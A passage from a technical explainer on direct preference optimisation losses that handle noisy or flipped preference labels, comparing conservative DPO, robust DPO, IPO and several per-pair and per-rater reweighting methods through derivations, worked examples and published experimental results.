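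L(s) = (1 − ε) ℓ(s) + ε ℓ(−s), where ℓ(s) = −log σ(s).

This is the soft-label loss with the same soft label, 1 − ε, for every pair. To find where training stops, take the slope of each part with respect to the margin s. The slope of ℓ(s) is σ(s) − 1, and the slope of ℓ(−s) is σ(s). The slope of the whole loss is therefore

(1 − ε)(σ(s) − 1) + ε σ(s) = σ(s) − (1 − ε).

It is zero when σ(s) = 1 − ε, which gives

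s = log((1 − ε) / ε).

Training raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one until the pair reaches this margin, and pushes the margin back down if it goes higher. Plain DPO has no such point, because its loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows.

With ε = 0.1, the margin stops growing at log 9, or about 2.2. Dividing by β shows how much the log-probability difference between the chosen and rejected responses has grown relative to the reference model, which is about 22 at β = 0.1.

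| ε | Stopping margin | Log-probability difference, β = 0.1 | Log-probability difference, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 29 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |

A difference of 22 is still a very strong preference. It multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

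### What changes on a flipped pair

In DPO, the weight of a pair in the gradient is σ(−s). Chowdhury and colleagues show that the cDPO weight is exactly ε lower, so it is negative when σ(−s) is less than ε. A step with a negative weight lowers the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

| Situation | Margin | DPO weight | cDPO weight, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
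| Stopping point of cDPO | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Model strongly agrees with the label | 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 |
| Flipped pair that the model strongly contradicts | −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 |

Smoothing subtracts the same amount from the weights of flipped and correct labels. This weakens the flipped pair's push in the wrong direction by only a tenth, but removes most of the weight of correct pairs that the model has already learnt. In the earlier spyware example, where the model had reached a margin of 2, a flipped label had 7.4 times the weight of a correct one. With cDPO, the weights are 0.78 and 0.02, so one flipped label offsets about 41 correct ones.

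Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers leads to a loss built directly on the assumption of random flips, −log[(1 − ε)σ(s) + εσ(−s)]. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the cDPO loss is an upper bound on it. With ε = 0.1, the strongly contradicted pair would have a weight of only 0.05 under this loss. The loss has no stopping point, but labels that conflict sharply with what the model has learnt have very little influence. The cDPO loss, by contrast, limits how far the model can go in agreeing with a label, but a label that the model contradicts keeps most of its influence.

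### Counting the noise twice

It seems natural to set ε to the estimated flip rate, but this counts the noise twice. With 10% of labels flipped at random, plain DPO already aims for a probability of only 0.9 on clear-cut cases, and smoothing lowers that target again. If p′ is the probability of the observed label and ε the smoothing value, the new target is

p′ + ε − 2p′ε.

*Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) proves a more general version of this result, in which ε can depend on the model's prediction. With p′ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the target is 0.82, and the margin falls from 2.2 to 1.5.

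The formula for label smoothing is the same as the one for random flips, so on average smoothing has the same effect as reversing a random share ε of the labels, without the randomness that real flips add. It therefore can't undo the shrinkage in preference strength that flips cause, and a developer who wants to restore the original strength needs a different correction.

The double counting becomes severe at high flip rates. With 40% of labels flipped and ε = 0.4, the target on a clear-cut pair is 0.52, compared with 0.60 under plain DPO, and the margin is 0.08 instead of 0.41. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the better response by about 2 instead of 58.

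An experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues fits this pattern. They trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and scored the reviews with the same model that had defined the correct labels. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.83 with cDPO, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.99 with plain DPO on clean labels. But plain DPO was less steady, dropping to 0.72 after 400 steps, while cDPO stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

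Smoothing did help in training a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with the smoothed reward model reached 0.87, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary one. This may be because a reward model mainly has to rank responses correctly, and shrinking all its scores uniformly doesn't change their order. In DPO, by contrast, the size of the margin directly determines how far the language model moves.

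### The relation to IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also gives each pair a finite target. Its loss, in the form that Chowdhury and colleagues use, is

(s − 1/2)².

IPO training stops at a margin of 0.5, which is a log-probability difference of 5 at β = 0.1. Conservative DPO (cDPO) stops at the same margin when ε is about 0.38, so at equal β, IPO stops at a much smaller margin than cDPO with ε = 0.1.

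The two losses differ away from that point. The slope of the IPO loss grows without limit, so a flipped pair at a margin of −5 has 11 times the gradient weight it had at the start of training. In cDPO with ε = 0.38, the weight is about 5 times its starting value and can never exceed 0.62. IPO therefore holds margins closer to their target but gives more influence to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. In the film-review experiment, IPO scored 0.82, almost the same as cDPO.

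Tang, Guo and colleagues place DPO and IPO in one family of losses, each defined by a convex function of the margin, and argue that the shape of this function determines how strongly training keeps the model near the reference. On this view, smoothing changes the DPO loss curve so that it rises at very large margins, which penalizes them.

Settings don't transfer directly between DPO and IPO. According to the 2024 documentation for *DPO Trainer* in Hugging Face's TRL library, the IPO option averages log-probabilities over the tokens in a response, while DPO adds them up, so the same β has a different effect in each.

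### Does smoothing weaken clear refusals?

The best argument for smoothing is that it limits the effect of memorised label errors. If a large model memorises individual pairs, plain DPO keeps widening the margin on all of them, including pairs with flipped labels. With cDPO, a memorised pair with a flipped label can push the model only as far as the stopping point.

But the same limit applies to correct labels, because smoothing treats every pair alike and doesn't identify the flipped ones. *RE-PO* criticises preference training in general for assuming that all labels are equally reliable, and cDPO with a fixed ε keeps that assumption. The next table shows the downside on clean data, where p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the chosen response.

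| Kind of pair | p | Final margin, DPO | Final margin, cDPO with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal of help with a serious crime | 0.99 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Fairly clear case | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Borderline case | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

As with random flips, the clearest pairs lose the most margin. The clear refusal loses more than half of its margin, while the borderline case loses about a fifth.

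The practical effect of this limit depends on β and the reference model. In the spyware example, the reference model gave the refusal a log-probability 5 lower than the spyware instructions. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, cDPO can raise the refusal's log-probability by up to 22 relative to the instructions, which puts the refusal far ahead. At β = 0.5 and the same ε, the limit is 4.4, so training would stop while the instructions were still more likely. The developer would need an ε below about 0.076 for the refusal to overtake them at that β.

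The protection against memorised flips varies in the same way. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, a memorised flip can still multiply the odds of the harmful response over the refusal by 3.5 billion. Settings strict enough to prevent this would also limit how much a correct label can raise the odds of a refusal.

Huang and colleagues offer a more precise argument against a single ε. The gradient from one label is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all the labels that raters might give. Without smoothing, the estimate is right on average but varies from label to label. With ε = 0.5 it doesn't vary at all, because both possible labels have the same effect, but it no longer contains any information about the preference. The value that minimises the expected squared error is

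ε = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that a rater prefers a given one of the two responses. This is 0.02 for p = 0.99, 0.18 for p = 0.9 and 0.48 for p = 0.6, so a uniform 0.1 is too high for clear refusals and too low for borderline cases. The formula probably recommends too much smoothing overall, because it considers one label at a time. Averaging over many similar pairs reduces the variation between labels, but it doesn't remove the bias that smoothing adds.

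Few studies have directly tested plain cDPO on preference data with only its natural errors. Chowdhury and colleagues trained two models on Anthropic's dialogue data without flipping any labels. With ε = 0.1, cDPO improved the win rate of GPT-2 Large over the starting model by 18%, compared with 22% for plain DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the improvements were 39% with cDPO and 46% with plain DPO. These figures measure general preference, and the published table gives no margins of error.

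Deng and colleagues call their soft-label method cDPO, but its soft labels differ from pair to pair, so it doesn't test uniform smoothing. Their comparison of plain IPO, which caps margins, with plain DPO is more relevant. A Llama 2 model's harmful-response rate, averaged over three benchmarks, was 28.6% with IPO and 25.7% with DPO. The whole gap came from one benchmark, so this is only weak evidence that capping margins makes a model less safe.

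### The setting in training libraries

Most developers who use cDPO do so by setting one parameter in a library. In torchtune, a PyTorch library, this is the `label_smoothing` parameter of `DPOLoss`. The documentation describes it as encoding uncertainty about the labels, and the source code applies exactly the cDPO formula. The EasyDeL library describes its version as a way to prevent overconfidence. Both libraries set the parameter to 0 by default, which gives plain DPO.

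Hugging Face's setting has the same name and default, but its description has changed. In the 2024 documentation, users turn on cDPO by setting `label_smoothing` to a value between 0 and 0.5. The current *DPO Trainer* documentation no longer mentions cDPO and describes the setting only for two other losses, robust DPO and EXO. Robust DPO uses the same number to strengthen the training signal instead of weakening it, as cDPO does. The recommended value for EXO is 0.001. Developers should therefore check in the code which formula their version applies. They should also avoid confusing the setting with `label_smoothing_factor`, a general option for ordinary classification targets.

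Huang and colleagues note that developers often choose ε by rule of thumb. The most common suggestion is 0.1, but the evidence for using it in cDPO is weak. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic's data, found that 0.1 worked best for robust DPO, and reused that value for cDPO. A smaller value might have narrowed cDPO's gap with plain DPO.

A developer can instead try several values, including 0, and compare how often each trained model ranks held-out pairs correctly. But if the raters share a bias, the model that has learnt it will score highest. For safety training, it is better to compare the values on pairs that experts have checked, and to measure clear refusals separately from borderline cases.

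## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Random flips shrink preference strength, and label smoothing shrinks it further. Robust DPO (rDPO) is meant to undo the shrinkage from flips. Chowdhury and colleagues derived it from a 2013 method by Nagarajan Natarajan and others for training classifiers on noisy labels. It uses a loss whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels.

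### Deriving the corrected loss

Let s be the margin in favour of the response that the unflipped label marks as chosen, and let ℓ(s) = −log σ(s) be the DPO loss. A flip changes s to −s. The corrected loss L therefore has to satisfy

(1 − ε)L(s) + εL(−s) = ℓ(s)

for every s. Putting −s in place of s gives a companion equation, (1 − ε)L(−s) + εL(s) = ℓ(−s). Multiplying the original by 1 − ε and the companion by ε, then subtracting, removes L(−s) and leaves

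L(s) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(s) − εℓ(−s)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaging this loss over flips confirms the result:

1. The average is (1 − ε)L(s) + εL(−s).
2. Written out, it is [(1 − ε)²ℓ(s) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−s) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−s) − ε²ℓ(s)] / (1 − 2ε).
3. The middle terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so the average is ℓ(s).

For example, with ε = 0.1 and a margin of 2, the clean loss is 0.127. The corrected loss is −0.123 if the label is right and 2.377 if it is flipped, so its expected value is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, the same as the clean loss.

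The formula becomes simpler because ℓ(−s) = ℓ(s) + s:

L(s) = ℓ(s) − εs / (1 − 2ε).

So rDPO is plain DPO with a constant reward per unit of margin. The same substitution turns the cDPO loss into ℓ(s) + εs, which penalises margin instead.

With plentiful data and the right ε, rDPO produces the same margins as DPO would on clean labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, a pair on which 99% of careful raters agree ends at a margin of 4.6 under rDPO and 1.35 under plain DPO.

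### The price in data

The corrected loss is right on average but varies more from label to label. At a margin of 2, its average over random flips is 0.127 for both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, but its standard deviation is 0.75 for ε = 0.1 and 4.9 for ε = 0.4. Training needs more pairs to average out this extra variation.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model's average reward can fall short of the best possible. With high probability, the shortfall is at most a constant times

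√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of weights being trained. κ is larger when the starting model's responses cover the relevant kinds of response poorly, and γ is the smallest slope that σ can have within the allowed range of margins.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The model is log-linear, which means that a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising term. Training only the last layer of a language model comes close to this.
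- Every label flips with the same known probability, below one half.
- True preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The responses come from the starting model and vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature.

| Flip rate | Factor in the bound, 1/(1 − 2ε) | Pairs needed, relative to clean data | Reward per unit of margin, ε/(1 − 2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
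| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 | 2 |

For neural networks, the paper's bound on the weight error has an extra term that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The theory also compares rDPO trained on flipped labels with plain DPO trained on clean ones. It has no matching bound for plain DPO trained on flipped labels, so it doesn't prove that rDPO is better on the same data.

### A push that never fades

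rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every pair's gradient weight. The table uses ε = 0.1 and gives the margin in favour of the response that the recorded label marks as chosen.

| Margin | DPO weight | rDPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 1.12 |

At a margin of 5, the gradient weight is close to zero under plain DPO but 0.13 under rDPO. The rDPO weight never falls below 0.125, however large the margin becomes, so training on a single pair would keep increasing its margin without limit.

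As Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, the extra push also applies to flipped labels, and it works only because the two effects balance. If the model favours the better response by a margin of 5 on ten similar pairs, and one of the ten labels is flipped, the nine correct labels push with a total strength of 1.185 and the flipped one pushes back with 1.118. The difference is 0.067, or 0.0067 per pair, which is exactly the push from plain DPO on clean labels.

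That balance requires the model to treat the ten pairs alike. If a large model memorises individual pairs instead, rDPO keeps widening the margin on the flipped one, as plain DPO does, but rDPO's gradient does not shrink to zero as the margin grows. This suggests that rDPO is more prone to overfitting than plain DPO over long training runs, though this is inferred from the formula, not measured.

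The constant push also makes good results on supposedly clean data hard to interpret. If rDPO with ε = 0.1 beats plain DPO on a dataset with no added flips, it may have corrected for random errors already in the labels, or the model may have benefited from larger margins, which a smaller β could also have produced.

The corrected DPO loss has no finite minimum because of the DPO loss, not the correction. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction works for other losses, including IPO. Applying it to (s − 1/2)² gives s² + 1/4 − s/(1 − 2ε), which is lowest at s = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), or 0.625 for ε = 0.1 and 2.5 for ε = 0.4. They did not test this version.

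### The 2024 experiments

In the film-review experiment with 40% random flips, rDPO scored 0.99 at all five checkpoints between 200 and 1,000 steps, matching plain DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO ended at 0.88 and cDPO at 0.83. Applying the same correction to a separate reward model raised the score after reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 on clean labels.

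The set-up suited the method. The flips were uniform, and the researchers had first removed pairs whose two reviews scored almost the same. Training covered the 10,000 pairs only about 1.6 times, so the model had little opportunity to memorise them. The score measured only how positive the reviews were, so overshooting the target did not lower a model's score.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, with no added flips, rDPO with ε = 0.1 improved GPT-2 Large's win rate over the starting model by 24%, compared with 22% for plain DPO. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the figures were 51% and 46%. The researchers tuned ε for rDPO on part of the test set but tuned no setting for plain DPO this way, which could easily account for the 2-point gain on the smaller model.

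### Later tests

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from rDPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and, separately, on 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general-purpose comparisons. They flipped up to 40% of the labels and gave rDPO the true rate of added flips. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses.

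In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found a clear benefit from the correction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, again supplying the true rate of added flips. A reward model compared the trained model's responses with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the unflipped data, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good.

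| Test | Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, Anthropic data | DPO | – | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| | rDPO | – | 81.6% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | DPO | – | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| | rDPO | – | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | – |
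| | rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | – |

In the test by Luo and colleagues, rDPO recovered about 85% of the performance lost to flipped labels at a 10% flip rate, but only 35% at a 30% rate. The theory predicts full recovery given enough data, so 20,000 pairs may be too few at the higher rate.

The length of training may explain why the two teams disagree. Nishimori and colleagues trained on the pairs once, and Luo and colleagues trained on them twice. After the first pass in Luo and colleagues' test, the older methods had similar win rates, from 29.3 to 30.4%. This is consistent with how the losses behave when margins are near zero. DPO and rDPO then have gradients that point in the same average direction and differ only in size, and common optimisers largely cancel differences in size. The two tests also differed in model, judge and β, so this explanation is a guess.

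Gains may also be small because plain DPO already learns to rank responses correctly under random flips. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with ideal data, a reward that ranks responses correctly is enough to improve on the starting model, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues support this. They estimated the weights of a linear preference model from randomly flipped labels. Averaged over flip rates of 10 to 40%, rDPO lowered the relative error in the weights from 0.632 to 0.406, but the angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.383 for both methods. In this setting, rDPO corrected the strength of the preferences but did not change the direction of the weights, which determines how the model ranks responses. A fair test on language models would therefore tune β separately for plain DPO, but each of the three teams compared the methods at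 a single β.

The formula behind any result labelled rDPO is also worth checking. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the cDPO loss under the name rDPO, with a plus sign where rDPO has a minus sign and no division by 1 − 2ε.

### Estimating the flip rate

The flip rate ε is known only in experiments that add flips deliberately. In rDPO, ε covers only random slips, but the agreement rate also reflects genuine disagreement between careful raters. If 80% of careful raters prefer the better response on every pair and nobody slips, the agreement formula still gives a flip rate of 20%. With ε set to 20%, rDPO would treat the 80% preference as unanimous and push the margin up without limit.

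Gold items avoid most of this problem because careful raters nearly always agree on them. If careful raters choose the gold answer with probability p, and ordinary raters with probability p′, then

ε = (p − p′) / (2p − 1).

With p = 0.95 and p′ = 0.86, the flip rate ε is 0.10. If the developer estimates ε from 400 pooled gold answers, the standard error is a little under 2 percentage points. The estimate will be too low if raters recognise gold items and take more care over them.

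How often raters give the same label when they see a pair again provides a separate estimate of the slip rate. Either estimate has to describe the labels used in training. If raters slip independently 10% of the time and the developer trains on the majority label from three raters, ε on clear pairs is about 0.03, not 0.10.

Developers can also choose ε by validation, as with cDPO. However, if the held-out labels contain the same flips, the ordinary DPO loss on them is lowest for a model that has learnt the shrunken preferences, so choosing ε by this loss tends to give ε = 0. Ranking accuracy avoids that bias but does not measure the size of the margin, which is mainly what rDPO changes. This is another reason to validate on pairs that experts have checked.

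*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that flip rates from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. This range is too wide to replace an estimate, because the constant push is six times as strong at 0.2 as at 0.05.

A single average flip rate also doesn't capture differences between pairs. Nishimori and colleagues show that the average is enough when the flip rate depends only on the position of the better response. For example, if raters miss the better response 5% of the time when it comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second, and the order is random, ε = 0.15 is the right value. But if raters miss the better response more often when a particular model wrote it, using the average corrects some pairs too much and others too little.

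### Assuming 20% when the true rate is 10%

Let ε be the true flip rate and ε̂ the value that the developer enters. With plentiful data, the model's predicted preference settles at

σ(s) = 1/2 + [(1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε̂)] (p − 1/2).

If ε = 0.1 and ε̂ = 0.2, the factor in square brackets is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. A true preference of 0.8 becomes 0.9, and the margin rises from 1.4 to 2.2. A true preference of 0.9 would become 1.03, which is impossible for a probability, so training keeps widening the margin, as it does for every pair with p of at least 0.875.

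| True preference p | Final margin, ε̂ = 0 (plain DPO) | ε̂ = 0.05 | ε̂ = 0.1 (correct) | ε̂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 | no limit |

An estimate of the flip rate that is too low still corrects part of the shrinkage, while one that is too high exaggerates preferences and can let the margin grow without limit. The clearest pairs are the most sensitive to overestimation. At p = 0.99 and a true flip rate of 0.1, any estimate above about 0.108 removes the limit. In practice, training ends before margins become infinite, so the damage depends on how long training runs.

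In simulations by Luo and colleagues, rDPO had a relative error of 0.445 when it assumed flips in labels that had none, compared with 0.162 for plain DPO. That error was higher than rDPO's average on flipped labels. A developer who is unsure of the flip rate should therefore start near the low end of the plausible range and include plain DPO in the comparison.

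## Losses that weight each pair separately

Conservative DPO and robust DPO both use one error rate ε for every pair, but raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* calls it ungrounded to assume that errors don't depend on content, giving the example of long responses, which are more tiring to judge. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for inconsistent labels on near-ties, but not for raters who misread a long technical answer when one response is clearly better.

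This example uses the same dataset as before, in which half the pairs are easy, with 2% of labels flipped, and half are hard, with 40% flipped, for an average flip rate of 21%. The table shows the value training converges to for a pair when 90% of careful raters would prefer the chosen response.

| Method | Final margin, easy pair | Final margin, hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 2.2 | 2.2 |
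| DPO on the flipped labels | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| rDPO with ε = 0.21 | no limit | 0.57 |

Applying the average rate to every pair corrects the easy pairs far too much and the hard ones far too little, so several newer methods adjust each pair's influence separately.

### A flip probability for each pair

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, gives each pair its own flip probability ε_x. The loss is

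−log[(1 − ε_x)σ(s) + ε_xσ(−s)],

which is the loss that follows from Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, with ε_x in place of a constant. A small logistic model predicts ε_x from six features of the pair: the average length of the two responses and the difference in length, and the same two quantities for their log-probabilities and for the rewards implied by the model being trained.

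The weight of a pair in the gradient is

σ(−s) × (1 − 2ε_x)σ(s) / [(1 − 2ε_x)σ(s) + ε_x].

The table applies this to the earlier spyware example, where a correct label had a margin of 2 and a flipped label had a margin of −2.

| Predicted flip probability | Weight at margin 2 | Weight at margin −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
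| 0.8 | −0.23 | −0.09 |

Above a flip probability of 0.5, the weight is negative and training favours the rejected response.

Training starts with ordinary DPO so that the language model first learns something about the preferences. It then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model.

The labels alone aren't enough to separate the two models. If 70% of labels on some kind of pair favour response A, raters may truly prefer A 70% of the time and make no labelling errors, or prefer it 90% of the time and mislabel 25% of pairs. The method's convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that the language model already predicts the true preferences. The features also don't include which response was chosen, so the flip model can learn that raters often err when lengths differ, but not that a label favouring the longer response is less reliable than one favouring the shorter.

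The main tests used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and UltraFeedback. The researchers built a random flip model from the same kind of features and flipped every pair whose flip probability under that model was at least 0.8. FA-DPO could use only the length features. In the next table, ranking accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model orders correctly, and the win rate compares its responses with those of the starting model.

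| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 64.4% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

Unlike random flips, these affected every pair with certain features, so the other methods learnt the reversed order on those pairs and their accuracy fell to near chance. FA-DPO avoided this, but the flips followed a pattern that it was built to find. Its lead in win rate was much smaller than its lead in accuracy. The gap in win rate was wider with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 40% of labels flipped, where FA-DPO reached 68.5% and DPO reached 56.1%.

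The developer has to choose the features, the length of the warm-up and how often to switch between the two models. In a test on another dataset with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised the win rate by 6 to 30 points, depending on the switching schedule. The added computation is small, because DPO already computes the log-probabilities that the features need, and the total amount of training data stayed the same.

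### A reliability for each rater

*RE-PO* estimates how reliable each rater is while the language model trains. It uses expectation maximisation, like the Dawid–Skene method, but the language model takes the place of the other raters, so one label per pair is enough. Let η be the probability that a given rater's label is right. Training repeats these steps:

1. Start with η = 0.9 for every rater.
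2. For each pair in the batch, calculate the probability that its label is right: w = ησ(s) / [ησ(s) + (1 − η)σ(−s)].
3. Update the language model with w as a soft label, so that the loss is −w log σ(s) − (1 − w) log σ(−s).
4. Move each rater's η a tenth of the way towards the average w of that rater's labels in the batch.

For the flipped spyware label at a margin of s = −2, step 2 gives w = 0.55. The pair's gradient weight is w − σ(s) = 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43, compared with 0.88 in plain DPO.

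The FA-DPO table also has 0.43 at a flip probability of 0.1. The two values match exactly at every margin if ε_x = 1 − η and training recalculates w before each step. The two methods therefore change the language model in the same way, and differ only in whether the flip probability comes from the pair or the rater.

*RE-PO* states that a very low w reverses the direction of training on a pair. The formula doesn't support this when η is above 0.5, because w is then always larger than σ(s) and the pair's weight stays positive. A label that the model strongly contradicts loses most of its influence, but it still pushes the model in the wrong direction, and only the other pairs can counteract it.

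The main non-safety results are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares responses with reference answers.

| Training data and method | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts, DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
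| UltraFeedback prompts, RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| MultiPref, RE-PO | 31.8% | 41.1% |

The UltraFeedback data doesn't identify raters, so the researchers treated all the labels as the work of one rater. RE-PO then has a single flip rate for the whole dataset, and its gain there can't come from spotting weak raters. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, so it is the better test of whether spotting weak raters helps. But the experiment has no version with one η shared by all raters, which would show how much the separate estimates add.

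The 7-point gain for Mistral also depends on tuning. With other starting values for η and other speeds for step 4, win rates fell to between 30.1% and 33.4%, which is still 2 to 5 points better than DPO. The researchers appear to have picked the best settings on the same benchmark they used for the main comparison. The method should add little computation, since the steps need only the margins and one stored number per rater.

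The method can recover a rater's true reliability if the language model's predictions are well calibrated. In a small experiment with artificially flipped labels, the estimates closely followed the true values. But *RE-PO* warns that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. A rater who disagreed with that model's mistakes would then look unreliable.

### A range of plausible datasets

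A third approach treats the training data as one of several datasets that might have arisen. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest loss across all datasets within a set distance of the real one.

Taken literally, this would make flipped labels more harmful. The worst dataset contains more of the pairs with high losses, and flipped labels tend to have high losses. Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, shifts the weight the other way. Its loss over N pairs with DPO losses ℓ_i is

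−β′ log[(1/N) Σ exp(−ℓ_i / β′)].

This loss multiplies each pair's ordinary gradient by exp(−ℓ_i / β′), divided by the average of that quantity over the batch, so a pair with a high loss counts for less. It corresponds to training on the most favourable nearby dataset, with a penalty for moving away from the real one. This makes sense if the developer believes that clean data would contain fewer pairs whose labels have low probability under the model.

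With β′ = 1, the usual setting, exp(−ℓ) is σ(s). Suppose a batch has nine correct labels at a margin of 2 and one flipped label at −2. The average of σ(s) is 0.80. The flipped label's weight is 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.13, and each correct label's weight is 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.80, also 0.13. In plain DPO, the flipped label would have 7.4 times the weight of a correct one. A worst-case version with the same β′ would raise that ratio to about 55.

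The developer has to choose β′. At 0.5, the flipped label in this example would have about a seventh of the weight of a correct one, and at 2 it would have 2.7 times the weight. Very large values give plain DPO. The formula adds almost no computation because it only averages losses that DPO has already calculated.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, compared Dr. DPO with plain DPO on the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF. A judge model preferred a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 80.8% of the time when the Llama model was trained with Dr. DPO, and 78.1% when it was trained with DPO. The two versions scored almost the same on a general conversation test (3.24 and 3.28), both below the starting model's 3.69.

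DPO-PRO narrows the uncertainty to the preference in each pair, leaving the mix of prompts and responses alone. In its simplest form, the idea works like this. Suppose the estimated probability that raters prefer the chosen response is p̂, and the true value could be anywhere from p̂ − δ to p̂ + δ. The worst case within that range is always the one that contradicts the model's current preference, so the loss becomes

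−p̂ log σ(s) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−s) + δ|s|.

This is the soft-label loss plus a penalty on confidence in either direction. With p̂ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the weight of a pair at a margin of 1 falls from 0.17 to 0.07, and training stops increasing the margin at 1.4 instead of 2.2. With the same δ and p̂ = 0.6, training never moves the margin away from zero. The penalty adds almost no computation, but the developer must choose the width of the range and needs a credible p̂ for each pair, either from several labels or from a model's estimate. The approach also keeps margins small where the vote was close, but does little about a unanimous vote that was wrong.

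### Limits on influence within a batch

Liu and colleagues begin by observing that a few pairs can dominate a training step. They measure a pair's influence by the squared size of its gradient. Suppose a tenth of the pairs have margins of −2 or lower, the rest have margins of 2 or higher, and all the margins are equally sensitive to changes in the model. The low-margin pairs then have at least e⁴/9 (about six) times as much total influence as the rest.

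CompassDPO limits this influence in two stages. The first is inactive for the first 30% of training, because early margins say little about which labels are wrong. After that, it mixes the reversed loss into a few pairs:

(1 − w)ℓ(s) + wℓ(−s).

The method uses the cDPO loss with a separate w for each pair, so the pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−s) − w. To set w, it first calculates how much reversing the label would reduce the loss, which is exactly −s. It then subtracts a common threshold from these values and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the results add up to one. Finally, it multiplies the results by 0.3 times the batch size and caps them at 1, so the average w in a batch can't exceed 0.3.

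The second stage caps large losses. It finds the threshold τ that separates the highest 30% of losses in the batch, and replaces each loss ℓ̃ above it with

(1 − λ)ℓ̃ + λτ.

The cap λ grows with the distance from τ and can't exceed 1. It is stronger when more of the batch has low or negative margins.

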